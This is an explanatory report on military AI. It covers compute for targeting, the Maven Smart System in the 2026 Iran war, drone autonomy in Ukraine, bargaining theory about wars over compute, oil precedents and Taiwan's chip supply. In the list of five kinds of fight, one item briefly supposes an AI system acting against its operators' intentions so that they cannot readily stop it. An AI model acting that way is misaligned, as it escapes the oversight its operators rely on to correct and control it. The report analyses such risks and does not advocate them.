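# Whether militaries will fight over computing power or against autonomous machines

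## How armed forces use computing power and autonomous machines

Armed forces use computers to find targets, plan strikes, move supplies and steer uncrewed vehicles. A growing share of this work uses artificial intelligence (AI), which requires a lot of computing power. Supplying that power takes specialised chips, buildings to house them, and electricity and cooling to keep them running. In future wars, states might fight to seize or destroy computing power, and soldiers might fight machines instead of other soldiers.

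Neither question is purely hypothetical any more. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In the first three months of 2026, Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*).

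### Compute, chips and models

"Compute" means the computing power used to build or run AI. It includes the chips and the electricity, cooling and networks they need to work. The chips that matter most are AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, which do a very large number of simple multiplications at the same time. An ordinary processor does far fewer things at once, which is enough for a spreadsheet but not for a large AI model. Most of the factories that can make the best AI chips are in Taiwan.

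An AI model is a file of numbers produced by training. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, such as labelled satellite photographs or a large part of the text on the web, and adjusts the numbers until the answers are right. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model, for example to label a new photograph. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training does, but an army that runs millions of them a day still needs plenty of hardware.

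The difference matters greatly when choosing what to bomb, because an attack on the computers that train models delays the next model but leaves the current one working. Bombing the computers that do inference interrupts whatever a headquarters is doing at the time. The difference shrinks in a long war, because conditions change and an army that cannot retrain its models is left with ones that work less well. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how US soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and went back to its developers to improve it.

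### On the weapon, near the front, far away

Armed forces use computing power on the weapon itself, on servers near the front, and in distant data centres. A drone can carry very little computing power but can use it without a radio link, whereas a unit needs a working connection to use the much greater power of a data centre.

Ukrainian firms train small, specialised models on limited data and run them on inexpensive chips inside drones, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarised by The Decoder. Because the models run on board, bombing a data centre would not affect a drone already in the air. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a navigation module for $50 to $100 that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked, a function known as terminal guidance. The study puts the hit rate of small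 piloted drones at 10 to 20 percent without this help and 70 to 80 percent with it, so that one or two drones do what used to take eight or nine. Some of the people behind those figures make the equipment, which is a reason for caution, but an improvement is plausible. Jamming breaks the radio link between pilot and drone, usually close to the target, and a drone with terminal guidance no longer needs the link by then.

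Servers near the front can run larger models than a drone can carry. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, wants computing power in containers "at the edge for the warfighter" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In June 2026 the weapons maker Anduril and Amazon's cloud division were promoting a mobile data centre for the front line (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). Such a container shortens the communications link that an enemy can cut, but it also puts expensive chips and a generator within range of enemy fire.

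The heavy computing happens far from the fighting, much of it in commercial data centres. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google host American national security work, including the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, through which the Pentagon buys commercial cloud computing. Kahn points out that the same infrastructure serves banks and ride-hailing apps. An attack on the military's share of a cloud data centre will therefore usually hit other customers too.

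Secret data is an exception. Mazol said that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $29.5 billion to build secure, government-owned computing under the name "AI Arsenal" (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). Government ownership solves the secrecy problem, but concentrating systems in one place is still a risk. South Korea's defence ministry moved more than a thousand military computer systems into one data centre for efficiency, and in 2016 North Korean hackers broke in and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to War on the Rocks.

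### One target, from image to strike

The best-documented case of all this working together is the Maven Smart System, a software platform owned by the US government and developed by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description, and a targeting officer, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, described the daily work in the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Neither explains what happens when a connection fails, and Probasco deliberately left out operational details because the system is in use. This report therefore infers the effects of a cut link at each step from how the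 work is divided.

A satellite or drone first takes an image with a camera or radar. This needs little computing, but the image then has to reach headquarters. If the downlink fails, headquarters has to work from an older image, and any vehicles it shows may have moved.

Next, a computer-vision model searches the image for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. This step, called inference, runs on servers with AI chips and can cover hundreds of kilometres at once. Everyone on the staff sees the results at the same time, with a yellow box around each object on the screen. Boxes on a map take much less data to send than the images behind them, which probably explains how Chabrier-Montijo's corps could use them over a low-bandwidth field network. When the connection to the servers breaks, the boxes stop arriving and analysts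 go back to searching by eye, which is much slower. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the firm's imagery.

Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their corrections are used in later training. Their review matters because Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in earlier tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. The software was also less accurate outside the deserts that dominated its training data.

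Detecting a launcher in an image doesn't establish whether it is a decoy, whose it is, or who lives nearby. The software therefore combines the detection on a map with radar signals, intercepted communications, written reports, and the positions of friendly troops and civilians. At Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections or answer an analyst's questions in plain English. Combining the data probably uses more computing than any other step, and it certainly depends on the most links. Losing one feed leaves the map incomplete, while losing the data centre forces staff to return to the old way of working. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalls that staff then spent 97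 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it.

Officers then check the candidate target against documents that the commander approved beforehand, which set out which targets are worth most, how certain an identification must be, and how to attack each type. The request goes up the chain of command for a person to decide. At an exercise in January 2023, the corps showed that it could review a sensitive target within two hours. Approval takes almost no computing, but it requires a channel to someone with authority. If that channel fails, the strike waits unless the commander has delegated the decision in advance or somebody gets through by radio.

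When approval is near, a ranking algorithm proposes which aircraft, gun or missile to use by comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. An ordinary server could handle this. The algorithm relies on the latest position reports, so a cut link would lead it to recommend, without warning, an aircraft that has since flown home. The order then travels to the artillery's fire-control software, or over a data link to an aircraft. In the 2023 exercise the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and had a B-52 drop live bombs on a range in North Carolina.

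After launch, a weapon's onboard computing determines whether it can keep flying without its headquarters. A cruise missile can, but a drone that a pilot steers by radio cannot. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), cameras record the result, and the software can review the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes.

Probasco found that in exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people using software matched the performance of the US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are easier than war, so the comparison may overstate the software's benefit. It also suggests how much an enemy would gain by knocking out the servers, since 20 people can't do the work of 2,000 by hand and the rest of the staff would no longer be there to help.

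### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans call Operation Epic Fury. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the total passed 2,000 within 96 hours, and the White House put it above 13,000 after 38 days.

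Taken at face value, those numbers mean that strikes slowed from a thousand on the first day to roughly 330 a day over the next five weeks. Planners spend months picking targets for an opening salvo, so the lower, steadier rate is probably the better guide to what Maven can sustain. That rate also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, as well as on software.

The platform has grown quickly during the war, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. Every US regional command was using it by March, when the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent budget item, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units. Defence officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day.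 The Pentagon now uses it for supply chains, troop readiness and budgets as well as targeting, and because of the war it also wants a better view of its own munitions stocks, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. An attack on the platform's servers in late 2026 would therefore disrupt supply, readiness and budget work as well as targeting.

It is hard to tell which language model the Pentagon relied on in the war's first days. CSIS writes that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language features until then, and quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. Yet in June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited a version of xAI's Grok with the efficiency behind the 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, reported that he did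 so in a sworn statement opposing a lawsuit that could shut down the gas turbines powering xAI's Colossus 2 data centre. Stanley also argued in the statement that such data centres are as basic to defence as munitions production. Both models may have played some part, but a declaration in defence of xAI's power supply is weak evidence for how much Grok contributed.

Maven has since moved off Claude entirely. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven's users had models from OpenAI and xAI by September. A large military system had changed its language model within months, during a war, and kept running. This suggests that no single company's model is irreplaceable,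 although an army that lost its model overnight in a missile strike would not have months to replace it.

People may also be unable to check the targets at this pace. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). But on the first day of the war, a US cruise missile struck a girls' school in Minab. Klare puts the toll at over 170 dead, most of them children, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts it at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

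A preliminary US investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. American maps did not show the change. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, while Defense One concluded that Maven lets target lists move faster than people can validate them. Both can be true, since outdated maps are an old problem and a thousand targets in a day leaves little time for anyone to notice an error. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so nobody outside can say how much the software contributed. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that Maven had reduced harm to civilians in its first trials in Somalia.

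The speed has not won the war either. By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still striking US forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven makes a military much faster at hitting targets, but the Iran war is evidence that this can fall well short of winning. That matters when estimating what a state would risk to capture or destroy this kind of computing.

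### Ukraine and China

Ukraine's nearest equivalent to Maven is Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield that also combines many feeds into one picture. One feed comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and sends the result to Delta within 12 seconds, The Decoder reports. Each station costs around $500, and the network covers about 20,000 square kilometres. Another Ukrainian tool, Griselda, transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian communications. Its founder claims that it replaces 99 percent of the human work, but nobody independent has checked that figure. Because the sensors are cheap and scattered, a strike on one achieves very little, but losing Delta itself would do more damage.

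Much less is public about China. Procurement notices suggest that its military has been trying to buy many of the same things as the American military, such as uncrewed vehicles and software for analysing intelligence. Contracts show what an army ordered but give little evidence of whether it works, so we can't tell from them whether China now has a working counterpart to Maven.

### Who chooses the target

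A person approves what Maven proposes, and Maven is not itself a weapon. Machines that attack vary in how much a person still does, and journalists often obscure this by calling any uncrewed machine "autonomous".

A person steers a remote-controlled machine and decides what it attacks. If the link to the operator fails, the machine is usually lost. The standard example is the first-person-view drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft whose pilot watches through its camera. Ground robots mostly work the same way. When Ukrainian forces attacked with uncrewed vehicles near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024, operators steered every ground robot by hand, according to the CSIS study that The Decoder summarises.

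Partial autonomy means software takes over some of the job while a person still picks the target. With the VGI-9 drone guidance system, for example, the pilot selects a vehicle, and the software follows it at up to 80 kilometres an hour and flies the drone into it. So jamming the drone during the last part of its flight no longer helps the defender much.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same definition. The Israeli Harpy is a long-standing example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives on the source. People choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar.

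Harpy is a few decades old and its software is simple by current standards, which shows that autonomy in this sense doesn't require much compute. Telling a soldier from a farmer, or a tank from a tractor under a net, is harder, and better models and chips help with that. The range of automatic recognition on Ukrainian drones has increased from 300 metres to an average of about a kilometre in combat. But CSIS found no fully autonomous system on the Ukrainian battlefield, meaning one that finds, selects and attacks targets on its own.

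### Five kinds of fight

The term "AI wars" can refer to several kinds of conflict, and an argument about one often doesn't apply to another. A war over compute starts because one side wants to gain compute or deny it to a rival, while a strike on compute is an attack on computing facilities during a war, whatever started it.

1. A fight to take compute. A state invades or coerces another in order to control its chip factories, its data centres or its stock of AI chips. This is a war over compute in the plainest sense, and it only pays if the prize still works after the shooting.
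2. A fight to destroy compute. The attacker wants the enemy's computers to stop, as it might want a bridge or a refinery gone. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites came inside a war that had begun for other reasons. Whether they disrupted any US military computing is unknown.
3. A fight to stop a rival's AI project. The attacker fears what the rival is about to build, and strikes early because it expects to be weaker later. The bombs might fall on exactly the kind of building that a fight to destroy compute would target, but here the AI project is the reason for the attack, and it could start a war between states that were at peace.
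4. A fight against an enemy's machines. Soldiers, or other machines, face drones and ground robots that a hostile army has sent. Compute is a means here, and the war can be about anything. This one is under way in Ukraine.
5. A fight against machines that no state controls. An AI system acts against its operators' intentions, they can't readily stop it, and somebody uses force. There may be no enemy government to deter or to negotiate with, and the data centre under attack may be the attacker's own.

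## Whether computing power is a resource states would invade to take

A state that wants more compute can buy or smuggle chips, rent time on someone else's, build its own data centres, or invade a country that already has them. Invasion makes sense only if the captured compute is worth more than the war costs and more than what the state could have obtained without fighting. The second condition is easy to forget when a resource is as valuable as AI chips are now.

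### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war is wasteful. Both sides lose soldiers, money and buildings, so both would have been better off agreeing to the final settlement before fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to show not only that the attacker expected to gain, but also why the two sides didn't find a deal they both preferred.

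In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war also inflicts losses of a on A and b on B, both measured as fractions of the prize's value, so a and b are smaller for the same war when the prize is bigger. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

Suppose instead that they agree to give A a share x and B the rest. A prefers the agreement to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer any share between p − a and p + b to war. This bargaining range has a width of a + b, the total cost of the war. The result holds if the states can divide the prize and don't prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value.

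Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and each side would lose 0.15 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, a total of 0.70, because the war destroys the other 0.30. A will accept any share above 0.45, and B will concede any share up to 0.75.

This calculation assumes that the winner captures the compute intact. Suppose instead that captured compute keeps only 30 percent of its value to the conqueror, because the fighting destroys some of it, the owner sabotages more and foreign suppliers stop sending parts. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.03 to A. B's limit stays at 0.75 if its compute survives a successful defence, so the bargaining range runs from 0.03 to 0.75. If the defence also damages B's compute, B's limit rises because B has more reason to avoid a war.

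In the strict model, two rational and well-informed states avoid war in both cases, since a deal exists in both. The cases differ in how bad peace has to be before A would rather fight. Suppose A can already buy or rent a tenth of the compute in dispute. If the prize would survive undamaged, A gains by attacking unless B offers it a great deal more. If the prize would be damaged, attacking would leave A worse off, so its threat to invade isn't believable and B has no need to give way. Lowering A's costs of war helps it little, because even a war without costs would be worth only 0.18 to A. If captured compute kept less than a quarter of its value, A would do better to accept nothing than to fight.

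The 30 percent is an illustration rather than a measured figure, because there is no publicly known case of an army capturing a large AI data centre and running it. The calculation also fails if A mainly wants to deny B the compute, since destroying the machines would achieve that. A state can therefore attack because it fears a rival's future power, even if it would not attack to gain more chips.

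### Why states miss the deal

One obstacle to a peaceful deal is that each state knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has good reasons to bluff. Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both are sure of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives them both that much. They could tell each other what they know, but a player who admits to weakness gets a worse deal, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

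Military AI probably makes this worse. States can count a rival's tanks in satellite images, but they can't see how well its targeting model works, and a state that demonstrates its software helps the enemy prepare for it.

Such errors are less likely to cause a war when capture damages the prize, though. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 80 percent while B puts A's chance at 40 percent. With the original costs and an undamaged prize, A insists on at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.55, so they fight. If captured compute keeps only 30 percent of its value, A will settle for anything above 0.09, which is far less than B will offer. Even when each side is certain of victory, A's minimum and B's maximum are both 0.15, so with these numbers overconfidence alone can't rule out a deal.

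Fearon's other main obstacle is commitment. A deal fails if one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Powell (2006) traced several versions of this problem to large, rapid shifts in power. In one, states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Compute could fit that description, because chips handed over in a settlement may help the recipient build better weapons and return with bigger demands. A supplier's promise to keep delivering chips is also weak, because the supplier can stop whenever its interests change.

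Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne, but doubted that they explain many wars, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell went further and argued that even when a prize can't be divided, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war. Compute is easy to divide in any case, since data centres already rent out single chips by the hour.

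The model leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thought the second kind very important in practice. A ruler who wants a national AI triumph and won't personally suffer for it may attack even when war leaves the country as a whole worse off.

### The record on oil

Oil is the closest precedent for computing power. Modern armed forces depend on oil, some countries have far more of it than others, and people have predicted wars over it for about a century.

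In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) reasoned that oil close to a border is easier to seize, and that conflict is more likely when one neighbour's oil is closer to the border than the other's. They tested this with data on the distance of oilfields from the borders between pairs of countries. According to their summary, *Asymmetric oil*, conflict is three to four times as likely when one country has oil near its border with a country that has none as when neither has oil.

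That is a large effect, but most pairs of neighbours are at peace in most years, so even four times the usual probability of conflict can be small. A statistical link also can't show what the fighting was about, because countries that share an oil-rich border may be fighting over the border rather than the oil.

In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), Emily Meierding, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, classified 180 conflicts between states in oil-bearing territory from 1912 to 2010 by the role oil played. Her concluding chapter, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, reports no "classic oil wars", severe conflicts that a state starts largely to obtain oil. She found fewer than twenty "oil spats", minor clashes that didn't escalate, and a few "oil campaigns", in which a state already at war for other reasons attacked to get oil. The one "oil gambit", in which a state seizes oil for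 a broader political purpose, was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. She attributes more than 85 percent of the conflicts, including the Iran–Iraq War, to causes other than oil.

Her explanation is that conquered oil is worth much less than oil at home, as she also argued on the political science site Good Authority. An invasion damages wells and pipelines, the conqueror has to hold the territory against people who don't want it there, and other states may retaliate. Conquest also scares away the foreign companies that many countries need to finance and run their fields, as she pointed out in Lawfare. In the bargaining model, damage and lost investment reduce the value of the oil, while occupation and retaliation raise the cost of the war, and a state can usually buy oil instead.

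Other specialists challenged Meierding's categories in *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021). Emma Ashford objected that Meierding's definition of oil wars left no examples because it excluded small clashes and attacks within larger wars. Jeff Colgan thought Iraq's invasion of Kuwait plainly met that definition, since Saddam Hussein badly wanted the oilfields and every war has several causes.

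Meierding replied that Iraqi archives show a leader who faced an economic crisis and believed the United States was trying to overthrow him, partly by manipulating oil prices. She accepted that Kuwait could count as a classic oil war. The dispute is therefore over whether almost a century saw one such war or none, and they are very rare either way. Her distinction between campaigns and wars resembles the distinction between a strike on compute and a war over it.

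Colgan's research suggests that oil makes states more dangerous as well as more tempting to attack. In a 2010 article, he found that oil-exporting states got into militarised disputes more than 50 percent more often than other states. His book *Petro-Aggression* (2013) attributes most of the danger to oil states with revolutionary governments, because oil money lets aggressive leaders act without having to please taxpayers or rivals at home. The statistics cover only 1945 to 2001, and revolutionary oil states are few. If the same mechanism applied to compute, the state with the most might be the attacker rather than the victim, the reverse of the usual prediction. The parallel is loose, since oil revenue often goes straight to a government while private companies own much of the world's compute.

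Oil isn't unusual among modern resources in rarely causing wars. Meierding cites Aaron Wolf's finding that states fought no wars over water between 1918 and 1994 and had only seven skirmishes. In earlier centuries, empires did fight for gold, spices, salt and iron. But by the time oil became valuable enough to fight for, around 1912, nationalism had made occupied people harder to rule, norms against conquest were emerging, and world trade offered an alternative. Compute became valuable under similar conditions, so the modern record is a better guide to it than the Spanish conquest of the Americas. This assumes that trade stays open, which it didn't for Japan in 1941.

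### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought much of its oil from the United States. Japan asked the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, to sell it more oil, but the talks failed. In July 1941, Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina to build bases. In response, the United States froze Japanese assets, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies followed. After the United States announced an oil embargo on 1 August, Japan lost access to nearly 90 percent of its imported oil, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

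Documents held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, record a growing belief within the army that Japan might run out of resources. On 12 September, the war minister told students to economise because of the embargo. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Netherlands East Indies Campaign 1941–42*, the Dutch had joined the embargo knowing that it exposed the East Indies to attack.

American officials had considered this danger and underestimated it. A State Department memorandum from mid-1941 argued that an embargo was less likely, for the time being, to make Japan move quickly against the East Indies, because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left Japan open to attack from all sides. Japan attacked in December and had conquered the islands by the end of March 1942.

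Retreating oil workers destroyed only some of the East Indies' wells, pumps and refineries, and the Japanese repaired a number of refineries and built new ones, according to Financial History (2020). But output in the first year was low. According to a wartime estimate in the History Commons archive, Japan needed East Indies crude to yield about 28 million barrels of heavy fuel oil a year, plus two to three million of aviation gasoline. By the same estimate, it had secured only about 11 million barrels of crude in 1942 and would have about 55 million available in 1943. These figures are rough because they were based on little firm intelligence. Japan also had to ship the oil thousands of kilometres to its bases and home islands, and American submarines sank its tankers.

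Historians still disagree about whether to call this a war for oil. *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance* (Walker 2024) treats the Pacific war as a resource war, fought for energy independence. Meierding classes the invasion of the East Indies as a campaign within a war that had begun for other reasons. Colgan objects that the campaign brought in new enemies, including the United States, and made the war far bigger. Both descriptions fit the facts. Oil doesn't explain why Japan was fighting in China, but the timing of its attack on the East Indies is hard to explain without the embargo.

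In Fearon's terms, Japan and the United States faced a severe commitment problem. Every month without imports left the Japanese navy with less fuel and a worse chance of winning, and the United States could have withdrawn any promise to resume sales at the next quarrel. The example supports a narrower fear than the usual one about scarce resources. Japan was already at war, lost most of its supply at once, and had a weaker neighbour with the oil it needed. All three conditions mattered, as did Japan's ability to put captured oil straight into its ships.

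### Whether conquered industry pays

Data centres and chip factories are industrial facilities, so past conquests of industrial economies are as relevant as past conquests of oilfields. The best-known evidence that such conquests can be profitable comes from Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which examines cases including Nazi-occupied western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Liberman found that ruthless occupiers extracted a great deal at a tolerable cost. People kept working because they needed wages and food. Modern industry produced more surplus to take, and railways and telephones helped occupiers run the economy and police the population.

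The opposing claim goes back at least to Norman Angell, who argued before the First World War that conquest no longer made a nation richer. Stephen Brooks updated it in a 1999 article on the globalisation of production. When a firm makes its parts in a dozen countries, an invader who captures one plant gets only one step of the process. Skilled workers can leave or stop innovating, and foreign investors stay away. The conquerors Liberman studied mostly took coal, steel, machinery and labour, which they could use without the consent of a supplier on another continent.

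For compute, each argument fits a different kind of facility. A working data centre needs relatively few staff, and an occupier could guard them and force them to keep it running, much as Liberman describes. An advanced chip factory is closer to Brooks's case, because it needs a constant supply of foreign chemicals, parts and expertise that an occupier can't obtain by guarding the site.

### How compute differs from oil

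AI chips are easier to destroy permanently than oil. Workers can burn oil wells, but the crude stays underground, and Japan restarted some of the East Indies fields within months. The owner can also deliberately destroy what an invader wants, and governments have considered doing so. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, recalls that in July 1940 the British sank the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, to keep it from the Germans. A US Army journal has published a proposal to bomb Taiwan's chip factories for the same reason if China invades. ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, can reportedly disable them remotely, and the Dutch government ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risk.

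Data centres are probably easier to capture in working order, at least in a surprise attack that leaves the power and cooling on. But the owner can delete the data and models remotely and keep copies abroad. Hackers can also steal a copy of a particular model without an invasion. The chips are small and valuable enough to be worth taking away by lorry, which makes them easier to loot than oil from an oilfield. But the owner can also move them before the invader arrives, and a state that wants chips can smuggle them in at much less risk than going to war.

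Captured compute also loses value quickly, unlike oil, which would burn just as well three years after it was seized. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines by Pilz and colleagues, found that the performance of leading machines had doubled every nine months since 2019. At that rate, a machine that was the world's best when captured would have a sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later. Companies also assume a limited life for their servers in their accounts. From 2025, Amazon wrote off some of its servers over five years instead of six, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta assumed five and a half years for most of its own.

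These figures describe a race for the most powerful machines, but an old chip can still run a finished model. A conqueror who wanted to label satellite images would lose less as the chips aged than one who wanted to train the world's best model. Hardware also breaks, however. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, and most were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An occupier without spare parts and experienced technicians would have fewer and fewer working chips.

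Because chips wear out slowly, a chip embargo is also less urgent than the oil embargo was for Japan. Ships burn oil every day, so a navy that loses its supply can calculate when it will have to stay in port. A state that can't buy new AI chips still has its old ones and falls behind over years. It has longer to find smugglers, design substitutes or wait for a change of government in the supplying country. In the bargaining model, this extra time reduces the pressure to fight now.

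Data centres and chip factories need more than chips and machines to run. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as the inputs that limit a country's AI. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, so chips captured by an invader would sit idle if it couldn't supply enough power or cooling. The paper's model is a diagram of causes and effects that hasn't been tested against measurements, but the engineering point is sound, because dense racks of AI chips need liquid cooling that older data centres often lack. An invader that seized oil fields would face shortages too, but several countries can supply pumps and drilling crews, while only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines for producing chips.

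Owners can also keep the knowledge out of reach when they build abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, decided in 2015 to build a factory in Nanjing, China, and later opened it. According to Kumar, TSMC kept the most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sent it over an encrypted line only when needed, in a form that could be used only once. If the Chinese government seized the factory, it would get the building and the machines but would no longer receive the data from Taiwan.

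Oil can be extracted only where it lies, but a state can build a data centre anywhere it can supply with power, cooling and chips, or rent compute in another country over a network. These are strong reasons not to invade for compute, and its current location is another. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of AI supercomputers in early 2025 and China about 15 percent, though these shares are approximate because the data cover only a fraction of the world's machines. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so nobody is going to invade either of them for its servers. Few states have a weak neighbour with a lot of compute, as Iraq saw in Kuwait a weak neighbour with a lot of oil. The Gulf states come closest to being such neighbours, and Iran hit the data centres there from the air, which can destroy compute but can't capture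 it.

The concentration of chip production also strengthens the case for worrying. As more countries began to produce oil, it became harder for any group of suppliers to cut off a buyer. Production of advanced chips has instead become more concentrated. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of them, according to Kumar, and one country's export controls can shut a rival out of much of the market. Rosemary Kelanic, whose book on oil and great powers the roundtable also discussed, argues that a market that works well in peacetime may stop supplying a state once fighting starts. A buyer of advanced chips today could therefore be cut off, as Japan was from oil in 1941, though it would gain much less by invading.

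Meierding warns that a belief in resource wars can help cause them. In *Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, she traces the belief to two old stories, one about people who must fight to survive and one about people who fight to get rich. Governments that accept either story may hoard supplies and restrict trade because they expect others to do the same. Their rivals then find it harder to buy what they need, and so have less reason to prefer trade to invasion.

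## Taiwan's chip factories as a motive for war and a restraint on it

A war over compute looks most plausible in Taiwan. The island makes most of the world's advanced chips, China claims it, and only about 130 kilometres of sea separate the two at the narrowest point. Some people think the chip factories make an invasion too damaging to attempt, while others think the factories give China one more reason to invade.

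### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that packs more transistors into the same area, though the numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. In late 2026 the newest chips TSMC was making in Taiwan used its 3- and 2-nanometre processes.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, at about 90 percent. The share is lower if "advanced" includes older generations. A researcher who counted 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre chips together told the Taipei Times (2023) that Taiwan made 80 percent of them and would make 66 percent by 2026. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, because Nvidia's latest AI chip, Rubin, is made in Taiwan with the 3-nanometre process.

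TSMC's site in Arizona is the biggest attempt to change this. Its first factory began mass production in late 2024 and makes about 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nanometres. (A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into chips.) The industry analyst Handel Jones estimates that TSMC's plants in Taiwan produce 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month and that Arizona provides 10 to 12 percent of the company's supply (聯合新聞網, *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting). A second Arizona factory should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, but by then TSMC expects to be making 1.6-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Taiwanese rules require TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind.

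Chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that encloses a finished chip and connects it to other components. Until TSMC and its partners have enough packaging capacity in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would hold up American-made chips too.

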